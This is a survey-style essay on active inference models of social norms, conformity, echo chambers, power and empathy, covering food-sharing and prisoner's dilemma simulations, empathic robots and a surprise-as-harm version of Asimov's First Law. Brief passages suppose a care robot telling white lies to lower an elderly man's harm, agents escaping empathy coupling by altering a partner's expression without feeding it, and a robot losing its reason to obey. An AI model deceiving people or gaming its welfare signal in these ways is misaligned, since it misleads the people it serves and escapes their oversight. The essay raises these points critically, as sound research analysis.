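For a pedestrian in a hurry, waiting has a G of 2 and crossing a G of 1. With no light to consider, she crosses 73% of the time. If a red light is nine times as likely when people wait as when they cross, seeing one raises her chance of waiting from 27% to 77%, even though her preferences have not changed.

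The cue gets its influence from what people have done before. Constant and colleagues represent this with counts, which grow as people act on their surroundings. If people have followed a rule nine times out of ten, ten breaches in a row would cut the rate of compliance from 90% to 45%. If they have followed it 900 times out of 1,000, the same ten breaches would cut it only to 89%. People thus learn the rule from an environment that earlier people shaped by following it, and each act of compliance makes the rule harder to change.

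### Evidence from people

Constant and colleagues call their model "purely theoretical", and the relation between Amelia and Bob is also a theoretical sketch. Both accounts draw on experiments designed for other purposes. In Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, some people went along with a group's answer even when they only had to compare the lengths of lines. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard varied the social influences in this task and found that people conformed partly for approval and partly because they treated the others' judgements as evidence. Morgan and colleagues later found that people followed a majority when they were unsure of their own ability and enough others had given the same answer.

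This fits the idea that people use one another to reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they conform to keep one another predictable. An experiment that Theriault and colleagues discuss comes closer. In a trust game, an investor may hand money to a trustee. The money multiplies, and the trustee may return as much or as little as she likes, with no risk of reprisal. Trustees generally returned what they thought the investor expected. Chang and colleagues, who ran the study, described the trustee's utility as:

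utility = money kept − θ × (what she thinks he expects − what she returns)

The number θ measures how much she minds disappointing him. Suppose she holds $40, thinks he expects $20 back and has a θ of 1.5. Her utility is 10 if she keeps everything and 20 if she returns $20, so she returns the $20. Theriault and colleagues point out that their own relation has the same form, although Chang's group interpreted the motive as an aversion to guilt. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expectations matter than it is for either explanation of why they do.

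Under the formula, if the trustee thinks the investor expects only $5, she does best to return $5. He gets a quarter as much as before, even though she is just as sensitive to his expectations. Similarly, an employer who treats a maid as well as she expects may treat her very badly if she has learned to expect little.

### What norm-learning offers, and where it stops

Learned norms have advantages as a constraint on an agent. Nobody has to write down every rule about queues, doors and other people's food, because the agent can learn the rules from the people around it and learn new ones when it moves. A promise gives someone a definite expectation, so an agent with a sense of should has a reason to keep it. Theriault and colleagues also note that bystanders rarely punish wrongdoers outside economic games, so people often have to manage without enforcement.

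Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, describe the motive as intrinsically fragile because it is epistemic, meaning that it concerns what a person can know or predict. The kitchen example shows one weakness. As Theriault and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, breaking Bob's expectation is a problem for Amelia only if she cannot anticipate his response. If she knows that he never complains, she can eat his lunch and still predict him. By the second month, he may expect her to take it. The constraint is therefore weakest when the agent understands people well and the victim is unlikely to resist.

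It also depends entirely on what people expect. Theriault and colleagues say that their logic works whatever the content of an expectation, and they give an example of how arbitrary that content may be. Some historians trace parts of Western individualism to the medieval Catholic Church's ban on marriage between cousins, which may have loosened clans' hold on their property. A person today can feel bound by such a norm without knowing or caring why anyone introduced it. Colombo (2013), in *Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance*, reaches a similar conclusion from theories of learning. If evolution shaped how people learn more than what they learn, they may well learn and obey norms that are irrational or even immoral.

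On a village council where women do not speak, the 20 other members might give a 5% chance to Amelia speaking. If she does, each of them experiences 3 nats of surprise, or 60 in all. If she stays silent, the total is about 1, so the council does better on prediction error. Her silence may harm her greatly, but everyone expected it, so the harm doesn't add to the total.

The same mechanism would protect a better norm once people had adopted it. If she keeps speaking until the members give her a 95% chance of doing so, the totals reverse, and silencing her becomes the surprising act. But she first has to get through the period when her speaking is surprising, and each member has a reason to wish she wouldn't start. Theriault and colleagues describe a woman who hears a sexist comment and must decide whether to object, without knowing if others will support her or turn on her. The more predictable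 her surroundings are, the more she has to lose. They conclude that people may even defend an oppressive order as long as it seems stable and their suffering is tolerable.

They find some hope in Martin Luther King's description of Black life in the American South as "living constantly at tiptoe stance", never knowing what to expect next. An order that looks predictable to the majority may be frightening and erratic for the people it oppresses, who then have less reason to preserve it. Protest can also make that order unpredictable for the majority, so that negotiating becomes easier than maintaining it.

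This explains some revolts, but an unjust order can be predictable for everyone. Among pigtail macaques, a lower-ranking animal bares its teeth to a dominant one and gives up whatever food the other wants. Both avoid a fight and know what will happen next time. A caste system with clear rules could be just as stable. Its victims could rightly complain of hunger and humiliation, but these would have to enter an agent's preferences in some way other than through unpredictability. In *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown accepts that these dynamics can motivate violence as well as bravery.

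### Keeping strangers and their opinions out

People can also keep their surroundings predictable by choosing whom to meet. Psychologists call the habit of seeking out agreeable information and avoiding the rest *selective exposure*, and it can extend to people. Theriault and colleagues suggest how this might contribute to prejudice. Someone who knows little about a group makes worse guesses about what its members expect, so talking with them takes more trial and error and feels more stressful. Avoiding or excluding them takes less effort. People who already resemble one another find conversation easy, come to like one another more, and coordinate still better as a result.

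This could produce segregation without any initial hostility, but the theory is only a brief sketch. Awkwardness with strangers also cannot explain all prejudice. Some people hate neighbours they have known all their lives, and an employer may exclude a group simply to pay its members less.

Opinions can separate in a similar way. *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) uses active inference to simulate confirmation bias and how it affects the formation of echo chambers. The underlying idea, explained in *The nature of beliefs and believing*, is that changing a deeply held belief is difficult, so agents give more weight to evidence from people who seem to share their view of the world. The more members of a group treat something as evidence, the more likely the others are to do so too. Eventually the group's beliefs may fit only its own interpretation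 of the world.

A calculation shows when such weighting would polarise two groups. Suppose one group gives a claim a probability of 60% and the other gives it 40%. Both hear the same 20 reports, ten for the claim and ten against. When a group fully accepts a report, it multiplies its odds for the claim by 1.5 if the report supports the claim and divides them by 1.5 if the report opposes it.

| Weight given to reports from the other side | First group's final belief | Second group's final belief |
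|---|---|---|
| Full | 60% | 40% |
| Half | 92% | 8% |
| None | 99% | 1% |

If each group gives all reports equal weight, the reports cancel out and neither group changes its view. If each gives opposing reports half weight, the groups end up far apart although they heard the same reports. Hearing only five opposing reports and giving them full weight would have the same effect. Showing people both sides therefore does little good if they discount one of them. *Science and sanity* adds that, in computational models, changes in such weightings can produce fixed beliefs that resemble delusions.

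Still, it can be sensible to trust some sources less than others. A doctor should give little weight to a pamphlet that has misled her before. This becomes a problem when people judge reliability by agreement, because they then count an error shared by the whole group as confirmation. Models can show that this process is enough to create echo chambers, but not how often it does so in real life. The field studies of social media and news feeds gave mixed results.

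Pressure to conform may also affect beliefs more directly. Theriault and colleagues imagine someone who faintly suspects that she no longer loves her partner of 20 years. He knows her well enough to notice small changes in her behaviour, so even having the thought may disrupt their life together, which gives her a motive to dismiss it. They think scientists can face similar pressure when their careers and friendships depend on a theory.

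### Who decides what others can expect?

So far, every member of the group has had the same means of influence, but in most groups some people's expectations count for much more than others'. Theriault and colleagues distinguish *stabilising influence*, in which a person conforms so that others will stay as they are, from *directing influence*, in which she gets them to do something specific. If Bob wants to avoid disruption, Amelia may be able to direct him just by telling him what she expects. A father can shape his children's values this way without threatening them, and a prison warden can direct prisoners by letting them know that he is watching.

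Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, apply active inference to this inequality. They draw on Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. In their account, that probability depends partly on attracting the attention of people who can help and partly on processing information well, and each reinforces the other. A minister with a large staff can examine more options than a citizen can, and her successes attract more attention and help.

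Powerful people also influence the *scripts*, or shared patterns of thought and behaviour, through which others interpret events. An "us versus them" story can be very effective because it greatly reduces uncertainty, replacing many difficult questions with one easy answer. Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that deporting immigrants will solve all of a large country's social and economic problems. The politician who tells this story gains attention, and people who act on it may help to make it true, as with the forecasts of bank runs.

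They contrast scripts that people follow with some awareness of the implications with *coercive domination*, in which people live by a script that often doesn't benefit them. The distinction is useful, but predictability alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. Tenants who believe that complaining is pointless will rarely complain, and their landlord will rarely respond, so everyone's expectations come true. Whether this is domination depends on what the tenants would choose if they understood their situation and had other options. The argument is theoretical, and it does not establish how much of any real politician's power comes from reducing uncertainty and how much from money, law or force.

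### Reasons to stay open

An agent that minimises surprise need not conform. Active inference gives agents a reason to seek information, and Theriault and colleagues reject the idea that the brain always tries to reduce prediction error. They say that people alternate between *constructing*, when they put up with the difficulty of new situations to improve their models, and *coasting*, when they rely on what they already know. The sense of "should" is part of coasting. A traveller who accepts a week of confusion in a foreign city is constructing, and may make friends there.

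There is also evidence that discussion with other people can improve reasoning. In a logic puzzle that Constant and colleagues describe, people must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 10 to 20% succeed alone, but about 80% do when they discuss the puzzle in groups. An agent that excluded everyone who disagreed with it would lose this benefit. The result is weaker evidence about moral disputes, where no such test settles the question and the group may benefit from the wrong answer.

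Planning further ahead can also help, because getting to know someone is hardest at the beginning. Suppose a resident shares a staircase with a new neighbour. If she avoids him, each meeting stays awkward and adds 1 nat of surprise. Getting to know him adds 6 nats at first and 0.2 per meeting after that. Forcing him out adds 20 nats through quarrels and paperwork, then nothing more. The table gives her total surprise.

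| Meetings ahead | Avoid him | Get to know him | Force him out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 26 | 20 |

A resident who plans only a short way ahead avoids her neighbour, and one who plans further ahead befriends him. If she plans further still, she does best to get rid of him, for the same reason that a longer horizon made the game-playing agent more willing to shoot. Long-term planning favours openness here only while expelling him is difficult, and laws against eviction may do more than her foresight to keep it difficult. Theriault and colleagues observe that a predictable social world helps people plan alliances and also choose the best moment for a betrayal.

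Mutual dependence gives people a stronger reason to cooperate. *Myth of objectivity and the origin of symbols* argues that people form larger identities by sharing beliefs about right and wrong, which also makes their dealings less surprising. It quotes the biologist Michael Levin, who says that once simulated agents merge with one another, cheating makes no sense because the victim would be part of the same self. Something similar may happen in a family or a crew at sea, where one person's failure quickly affects everyone.

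However, even when the self expands to include others, some people remain outside it. The same essay says that societies build trust through practices that align the group and label deviants, and it suggests that our moral identities may have begun with a preference for familiar accents. It also notes that even the commandment not to kill originally protected members of the group. A refugee with an unfamiliar accent, on whom nobody in the town yet depends, can expect little from this kind of cooperation unless someone there cares what happens to him.

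## Knowing another's need and acting on it: food sharing and the prisoner's dilemma

Someone can know that another person is in need and not be inclined to help. Two studies of simple artificial agents separate this knowledge from concern. In both, the researchers gave some agents better information about a partner and others a stake in how the partner fared, and only the agents with a stake helped reliably.

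### One agent with food and one without

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) starts from Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys. De Waal separated two monkeys with a mesh and let only one reach the food, and that monkey would share it with the other.

In the simulated version, a "possessor" has food and a "partner" has none and can do nothing to get it. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. At each step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the partner's energy High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

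The possessor has a prior preference P* that gives High a probability of 0.95 and Low 0.05. Its *drive*, the quantity it learns to keep down, is the surprise of its current state under that preference:

D = −ln P*(state)

This is 0.05 nats for High and 3.00 nats for Low. The possessor gains reward when its drive falls and loses reward when the drive rises.

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs for each. Under *cognitive empathy*, the possessor observes the partner's energy, but its drive depends only on its own. Under *affective empathy*, it cannot observe the partner's energy, but part of the partner's drive counts towards its own:

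D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

The number w is the weight an agent gives to another's welfare. A possessor has *full empathy* if it has both the information and the coupling, and no empathy if it has neither.

| Condition | Observes the partner's energy | Partner's energy affects its drive | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | To pass food rarely |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | To pass food rarely |
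| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, more than the partner needed |
| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the partner was Low |

Episodes could last up to 2,000 steps. They became long with coupling, but without it they did not lengthen during training, whether or not the possessor could see that its partner was starving.

A single step explains the difference. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. If the possessor eats, it is certain to stay High. If it passes the food, it has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.35 nats.

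| Possessor | Expected drive after eating | Expected drive after passing |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Coupling weight of 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Without coupling, eating is better, and the figures would be the same if the partner were High, so knowing that the partner is hungry gives the possessor no reason to act differently. With coupling, the partner's hunger makes eating 1.50 nats worse, and passing becomes much better.

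In this example, the possessor shares if the weight is above 0.1, which is its own risk of decline. But if both agents are Low, it feeds itself first unless the weight is above 1. At a weight of 0.5, it accepts some risk for its partner's sake but will not go hungry in its partner's place.

The episode ended for both agents when the partner starved, but this gave a selfish possessor no reason to share. A possessor that always eats has a steady drive, so it earns no further reward and loses nothing when the episode stops.

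Coupling without information worked well here because a simple routine is enough. A possessor that alternates between eating and passing leaves each agent hungry 5% of the time. A possessor that can see its partner's state, and passes only when it is High and the partner is Low, is hungry about 1% of the time, and its partner about 9%. The two figures cannot add up to less than 10% because one agent misses a meal at every step. The information therefore mainly helps the possessor look after itself. Yoshida and Man likewise found that the partner was seldom hungry under affective empathy. With several partners or scarce food, a possessor that couldn't tell who was hungry would waste much of its help.

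### When helping is cheap

Passing food makes the possessor less secure, but Yoshida and Man's second environment suggests that an uncoupled agent would not help even if helping barely reduced its security. The partner sits at the left end of a row of five squares, and the food is at the right end. Energy is now a continuous quantity that falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. Drive is the squared distance from a set point of zero, so too much food is also bad. The episode ends if either agent's energy goes above 1 or below −1.

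A meal in this world lasts about 33 steps, and carrying one to the partner and walking back takes ten, so the possessor has plenty of time to feed them both. But in 20 runs per condition, uncoupled possessors did not learn to help, even when they could observe the partner's energy.

In the third environment, both agents move around an open field and can collect, eat and pass food. Accidents occasionally cut an agent's energy to −0.7 and leave it unable to move. It then dies after about 300 steps unless its partner brings it food. Coupled agents learned to bring the food. In one recorded sequence, an agent collects food, returns to its stranded partner and gets it moving again.

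Uncoupled agents did not learn to rescue each other, although either might have needed rescuing later and mutual help could have benefited both. They ran on the same network, so if one had learned to help, the other would have too. They probably never learned this because each was rewarded only for changes in its own energy, and rescuing the other brought no immediate reward.

In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) found the same result in the same three environments. They concluded that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

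### Reading hunger from an expression

In these tests, the possessor received the true value of its partner's energy from the simulation. Animals have to judge one another's needs from faces and behaviour. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers computed from its energy by a fixed random network that is the same for both agents. The possessor learns a *decoder* that infers its energy from its own expression, then applies that decoder to the partner's expression.

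They tested this in the food-sharing and grid worlds, again with 20 runs per condition. Some possessors observed the raw expression, and others observed the decoded energy. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived in the grid, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
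| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Partners lasted about that long when possessors only observed them, however accurately the possessors could read them.

Coupled possessors did better with a trained decoder, but even an untrained one prolonged survival, which Yoshida and Man had not expected. They saw no such effect in the food-sharing world and suggest that the continuous energy scale may explain the difference. An untrained decoder's reading is garbled but still changes with the partner's energy. In some runs, feeding the partner may have improved the reading by chance, which would fit the wide confidence intervals.

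The method assumes that a partner's expressions mean what the possessor's own would mean. A zoo visitor might mistake a macaque's bared teeth for a smile, and a possessor could similarly misread a different kind of partner and withhold food when that partner is starving.

The experiments also gave the possessor no way to escape the coupling. Someone who finds a beggar's distress painful can ease that discomfort by giving him money or by crossing the street. Similarly, an agent that could look away, or change its partner's expression without relieving the partner's hunger, might find that easier than sharing.

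### Could concern arise by itself?

Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5 themselves, so their results show more about the effects of concern than about its origin. Some writers on AI alignment have asked whether a selfish learner might acquire concern by accident. The essay *Against empathy-by-default* quotes an argument that it might. Suppose an agent learns to estimate reward from its internal representation of events, and it represents eating in much the same way whoever eats. It may then assign some reward to another agent's meal as well, which the argument's author calls "proto-empathy".

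The comment *I expected quite different argument for empathy* accepts that this would happen at first but predicts that it would fade as the agent learns to tell the two cases apart. It notes that territorial mammals do not show general empathy. It also quotes a suggestion that a brain could sort the same signal by friend and enemy, producing shared happiness for friends and schadenfreude for enemies.

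Possessors with cognitive empathy never developed useful concern, but this is weak evidence against proto-empathy because the setup gave it little chance to appear. Possessors received their own energy and the partner's as separate inputs, and the program computed their reward directly from their own energy. An agent that learned its rewards from pictures of people eating might behave differently.

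### How much concern does cooperation take?

In food sharing, the partner can neither help nor harm the possessor. Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that can do both to each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

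| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the partner does, defecting pays the agent more, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. The agent scores each action by combining its own prospects with its partner's:

G = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other)

Here G(self) is the negative of the agent's expected payoff, G(other) is the negative of the partner's, and λ is the weight on the partner's payoff. A λ of 0 means pure self-interest and a λ of 1 means pure altruism. This scale differs from Yoshida and Man's because raising λ also reduces the weight on the agent's own payoff. Their w of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third.

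The experiments test concern for the partner more than surprise minimisation, because G here is a payoff with its sign reversed. If the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 were converted into preferred probabilities of about 0.86, 0.12, 0.016 and 0.006, a self-interested agent would in effect "expect" to exploit its partner most of the time. The study does not cover agents that try to match such a distribution. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their main results should hold for any agent that predicts its partner separately from valuing the partner's outcomes, whether or not it uses active inference.

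The formula makes it possible to work out how much concern cooperation requires. Let p be the chance that the partner will cooperate. If the agent cooperates instead of defecting, its own expected payoff falls from 4p + 1 to 3p, a loss of p + 1. The partner's rises from 1 − p to 5 − 2p, a gain of 4 − p. The weighted advantage of cooperating is therefore:

λ(4 − p) − (1 − λ)(p + 1) = 5λ − p − 1

Cooperating is better when λ is greater than (p + 1)/5. This threshold is 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if the partner is certain to cooperate. Oddly, the agent needs more concern to cooperate with a partner who cooperates than with one who defects, because defecting gains it two points against a cooperator but only one against a defector.

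In most of the simulations, agents played 100 rounds and chose with some randomness, so cooperation rises steeply around the threshold instead of switching on at once. Some agents also learned about their partners by keeping many guesses about a partner's character, including the partner's λ, and giving more weight to those that predicted the partner's moves well. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ, averaged over 20 runs.

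| Shared λ | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

With learning, cooperation passed 50% at a λ of about 0.40. Learning made a real difference near the threshold and hardly any above it.

The ability to learn about each other also made no difference to agents without concern. In 25 runs, pairs with a λ of 0 never settled into cooperation, with or without this ability. Pairs with the ability and a λ of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. A purely self-interested agent that recognises a cooperative partner can gain by defecting against it.

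A related experiment fixed the partner's λ at 0.7, which made it highly cooperative, and varied the other agent's. Learning raised mutual cooperation only from 1.8% to 2.2% when the other agent's λ was 0.2, and from 46.9% to 52.8% when it was 0.4. But elsewhere the paper reports 49% for the 0.2 and 0.7 pair without learning. The 1.8% figure seems more reliable because it follows from the formula. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the advantage of cooperating is −1 for an agent with a λ of 0.2, and at the level of randomness in the study's analysis, its chance of cooperating is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%.

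### Cooperating with someone who never does

An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with partners that had no concern for it. Against a self-interested partner, it earned 4.99 points less per round, out of a possible 5. In a separate test with fixed strategies, it cooperated in at least 97% of rounds with every partner. One partner always defected and collected 5 points a round while the agent got nothing, even though the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly.

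The agent was acting correctly by its own standard. Each time it cooperated with a defector, it gave up one point and the partner gained four, which is a net gain when λ is 0.6. A woman who gives her wages to a brother who will spend them on drink could reason in much the same way. The formula even gives cooperation a larger advantage when the partner is certain to defect (2) than when the partner is certain to cooperate (1).

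With these payoffs, no fixed weight solves the problem for an agent that considers only the current round, because λ would have to be above 0.4 for the agent to cooperate with a cooperator and below 0.2 for it to defect against a defector. A fixed weight can work with other payoffs. If the payoff were 4 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, an agent with a λ of 0.3 would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

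Albarracin and colleagues also found that highly concerned pairs quickly returned to cooperation after an isolated defection, which they compare to apology and forgiveness. But an agent with a λ of 0.7 has reason to cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do, so it would keep cooperating even if its partner exploited it endlessly.

The game is too simple to reveal much about an agent's motives. When the researchers gave agents a negative other-regarding weight, so that each valued the other's losses, pairs defected in every round. Indifferent pairs defected in 99.9% of rounds. Malicious and indifferent agents would behave very differently in a world where they could go out of their way to hurt someone.

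Planning further ahead can reduce how much concern an agent needs to cooperate, but it does not remove the need. In one test, an agent planned up to three rounds ahead against a partner with the same λ that planned only one. This reduced mutual cooperation from 52.9% to 46.1% at a λ of 0.4 and had almost no effect at 0.5 and above. But when an agent with a λ of 0.3 faced *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised its cooperation from 47% to 95%.

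An agent with a λ of 0.3 gains half a point of weighted payoff in the current round by defecting against a cooperator. If the partner then retaliates, the agent's best option in the next round is worth two points less. An agent that considers both rounds therefore has a good reason to cooperate. The threat of retaliation can make up for weak concern for the partner, but it protects only partners who can retaliate.

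Many programs divide a plan's total score by its length, which can easily distort such comparisons. Albarracin and colleagues warn that this makes choices more random as plans get longer, so the added randomness could be mistaken for an effect of foresight. They did not divide the total.

### Robots that make room

Moving robots offer a more practical test, because a robot that gives way has to take a longer route. In *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents*, Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024) added empathy to an active inference controller for mobile robots. According to Albarracin and colleagues, the robot uses a model like its own to simulate another robot's point of view, and it can choose actions that lower the other's expected free energy.

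Compared with standard active inference, adding empathy to one of two robots shortened the other's path by 13.7%, widened the gap between them by 25.8%, and lengthened the empathic robot's own path by 8.2%. If each would otherwise have travelled ten metres, the other robot would travel 1.37 metres less and the empathic robot 0.82 metres more. Judged by distance alone, this is worthwhile if the empathic robot gives the other's distance at least 60% of the weight it gives its own. The wider gap would count as a further benefit.

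This result complements the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can help only by choosing an action that the designers have labelled "cooperate". A robot in a corridor has to find out which movements will help. But it helps with only one task, and shortening someone's route takes much less understanding than knowing what is good for them.

Matsumura and colleagues' robot also behaved more socially among altruistic others and less socially among selfish ones, unlike the agents with a fixed λ. This adjustment would limit exploitation by robots that never give way. But it could be unfair in a hospital corridor, where a robot that judged a patient on crutches by his movements might give him less room because he couldn't step aside.

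### Should concern depend on being returned?

Albarracin and colleagues propose a similar repair for their own agents but did not test it in this study. An agent would adjust its λ according to the concern it infers in its partner. It could withdraw from someone who keeps exploiting it and care more about someone who reciprocates. They also report ongoing work on agents whose λ depends on their own resources.

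This would resemble some accounts of human empathy. According to *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, people often assume that empathy evolved because it promotes reciprocal altruism, in which animals that help others tend to be helped in return. If so, we might expect empathy to weaken towards those who never reciprocate.

In a simple version of the repair, the agent could multiply a weight of 0.6 by p, its estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate. The advantage of cooperating would then be 3p − p − 1, or 2p − 1, so the agent would cooperate when p is above 50% and defect when it is below.

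However, the rule makes cooperation depend on the agents' initial estimates of each other. Suppose two such agents choose with the same randomness as before and revise their estimates each round to match the other's chance of cooperating. If both start with an estimate of 60%, their chance of cooperating rises to 69%, 82% and then 93% over successive rounds. If both start at 40%, it falls to 31%, 18% and then 7%. Two agents with the same capacity for concern can therefore end up almost always defecting because each was slightly suspicious at the start. An exploiter could also do a few early favours to raise the other's estimate, then defect once the stakes were high.

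Sharing only with agents likely to reciprocate does the most harm to those who have nothing to offer. The partner in Yoshida and Man's study cannot take any action, so it can never return a favour. A possessor that followed this rule would let the partner starve, even if it knew exactly how hungry the partner was. Infants, animals and people in a coma would be in much the same position.

Albarracin and colleagues also consider letting agents see how others have treated their past partners. Defection would then damage an agent's reputation, and they expect that less concern would be enough for cooperation. This would discourage exploitation without requiring the victim to care less about anyone. But it works only if onlookers notice mistreatment and object to it, and a group that has learned to expect it may do neither.

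Another possibility is to make most of the weight depend on reciprocity but give it a minimum. In the food-sharing example, a well-fed possessor feeds its partner if w is above 0.1, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.09. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent has reason to refuse to cooperate with a partner who is certain to defect as long as λ is below 0.2. A minimum of 0.15 would keep the helpless partner fed without letting the defector reliably exploit the agent. One minimum can do both here because giving away a meal harms the possessor little compared with how much it helps the partner. If feeding the partner meant a 30% risk of going hungry, the possessor would need a λ of at least 0.23, which is above the 0.2 limit, and somebody would have to decide whether protecting the partner was worth being open to exploitation.

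## Treating other agents' surprise as harm

The agents in the food-sharing and prisoner's dilemma experiments cared about a partner's energy or points, which the researchers had chosen to represent its welfare. A general-purpose assistant would need a measure of welfare that works for anyone it meets. Some active inference researchers propose using surprise as this measure too. On this view, an agent harms others by making their lives improbable under their own models.

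### Well-being as evidence for a model

Da Costa and colleagues define the well-being of any being as the log evidence for its model of the world, and harm as the negative of that:

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

Here d is the data the being has at a given time, and P(d) is the probability its own model gives them. Harm is therefore the being's surprise, measured in nats, which in practice an agent would estimate with free energy. Yoshida and Man's possessor already counted part of its partner's surprise as its own. But they fixed in advance which energy levels the partner should find surprising, whereas Da Costa and colleagues use the being's whole model, including what it has learned to expect.

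They describe this definition as fairly established in the active inference literature. They also note that equations based on it reproduce known patterns in biological populations under stress, though they call this support post hoc. This support may show that the quantity tracks how well organisms are coping, but it gives little evidence about whether the quantity covers everything that is bad for a person.

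An agent is aligned with another, in this sense, when it behaves as the other's model predicts. A user's model of helpful behaviour assigns a high probability to an assistant doing its tasks as she intended and a low probability to it deleting her files. Da Costa and colleagues point out that an agent can fit someone's model without being useful to them. A rock that lies still does what everyone expects, so it is aligned in this sense but not helpful.

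### A First Law in four steps

Da Costa and colleagues turn to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to get from alignment to help. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov invented these laws partly to write stories about how they fail, and Da Costa and colleagues use them to illustrate their mathematics rather than as a practical solution.

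Suppose a care robot lives with Henry, an elderly widower. The robot first has to infer Henry's model from what he does. It starts out thinking he is equally likely to expect company or quiet in the afternoon. He would open the door to a caller 90% of the time if he expects company and 30% of the time if he expects quiet. After he has opened it to three callers in a row, the odds are 27 to 1 that he expects company, a probability of about 96%.

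Next, the robot estimates harm. If Henry's model gives a probability of 0.9 to the kind of afternoon he expects, that kind causes him 0.11 nats of harm and the other kind causes 2.30. Allowing for its remaining doubt about Henry, the robot calculates an expected harm of 2.22 nats for an afternoon alone and 0.18 nats for an afternoon with a visitor.

The robot also needs a preference about Henry's harm. Da Costa and colleagues suggest a distribution that decays exponentially, so that each extra nat of harm reduces the preference for an outcome by the same factor. If that factor is about 2.7, the robot prefers low harm to high harm by 0.9 to 0.1. A designer could make the robot more protective by doubling the rate of decay, which would raise the 0.9 to 0.99.

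Finally, the robot chooses a plan by its expected free energy, with Henry's harm as the only outcome that counts:

G = D( forecast of his harm ‖ preferred harm ) + ambiguity about his harm

With the 0.9 preference, inviting a neighbour has a risk of 0.03 nats and leaving Henry alone has a risk of 2.07. If his mood is equally easy to read in both cases, the robot is nearly eight times as likely to invite the neighbour as to leave Henry alone. If his mood is hard to read, the ambiguity term gives the robot a reason to find out how he is, for example by asking him.

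Inferring the model is by far the hardest step. In the calculation for Henry, there were only two possible models, and they differed in a single expectation, but a real person's model could differ from the robot's in its whole structure. Assuming that others are like oneself makes the inference much easier, but that assumption would fail for a teacher with a very young pupil. Da Costa and colleagues say that agents able to represent others with different models have yet to be developed, so their First Law is an untested mathematical sketch.

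They call an agent *empathetic* if it has beliefs about another's mental state, and they warn that such an agent isn't necessarily benevolent. A fraudster also wants to know what Henry expects in the afternoon. Even a benevolent agent might deceive him for his own good, as people do with white lies. If a neighbour cancels, the robot could lower his harm for the day by telling him that she is only running late.

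To protect several people, the robot needs a single preference over the harm to all of them. It could treat each person equally and independently by multiplying together its preferences about harm to each one. If those preferences are exponential, the expected preference depends only on total harm, so ten nats of harm to one care home resident count the same as one nat to each of ten residents. A preference that fell steeply above two nats would instead protect the worst-off resident. Da Costa and colleagues describe this choice as a complex ethical and societal question beyond the scope of their paper.

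### Obedience learned from the First Law

Da Costa and colleagues intend the agent to learn the Second and Third Laws from experience rather than having them built in. They restore the variables that the First Law leaves out, such as the robot's own condition, and give each a *flat* preference, which favours no value over any other. The agent then learns which values help it keep harm to people low. It should learn to obey, because disobedience surprises people, and it might learn to protect itself, because it cannot help anyone once it has been destroyed.

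Treating surprise as harm gives a robot a reason to obey orders as long as people expect robots to obey. If Henry gives obedience a probability of 0.95, a refusal causes him 3.00 nats of harm and compliance only 0.05. But if he has come to see his robot as stubborn and gives obedience a probability of 0.2, compliance causes 1.61 nats and refusal 0.22. A robot that disobeyed often enough would therefore lose this reason to obey.

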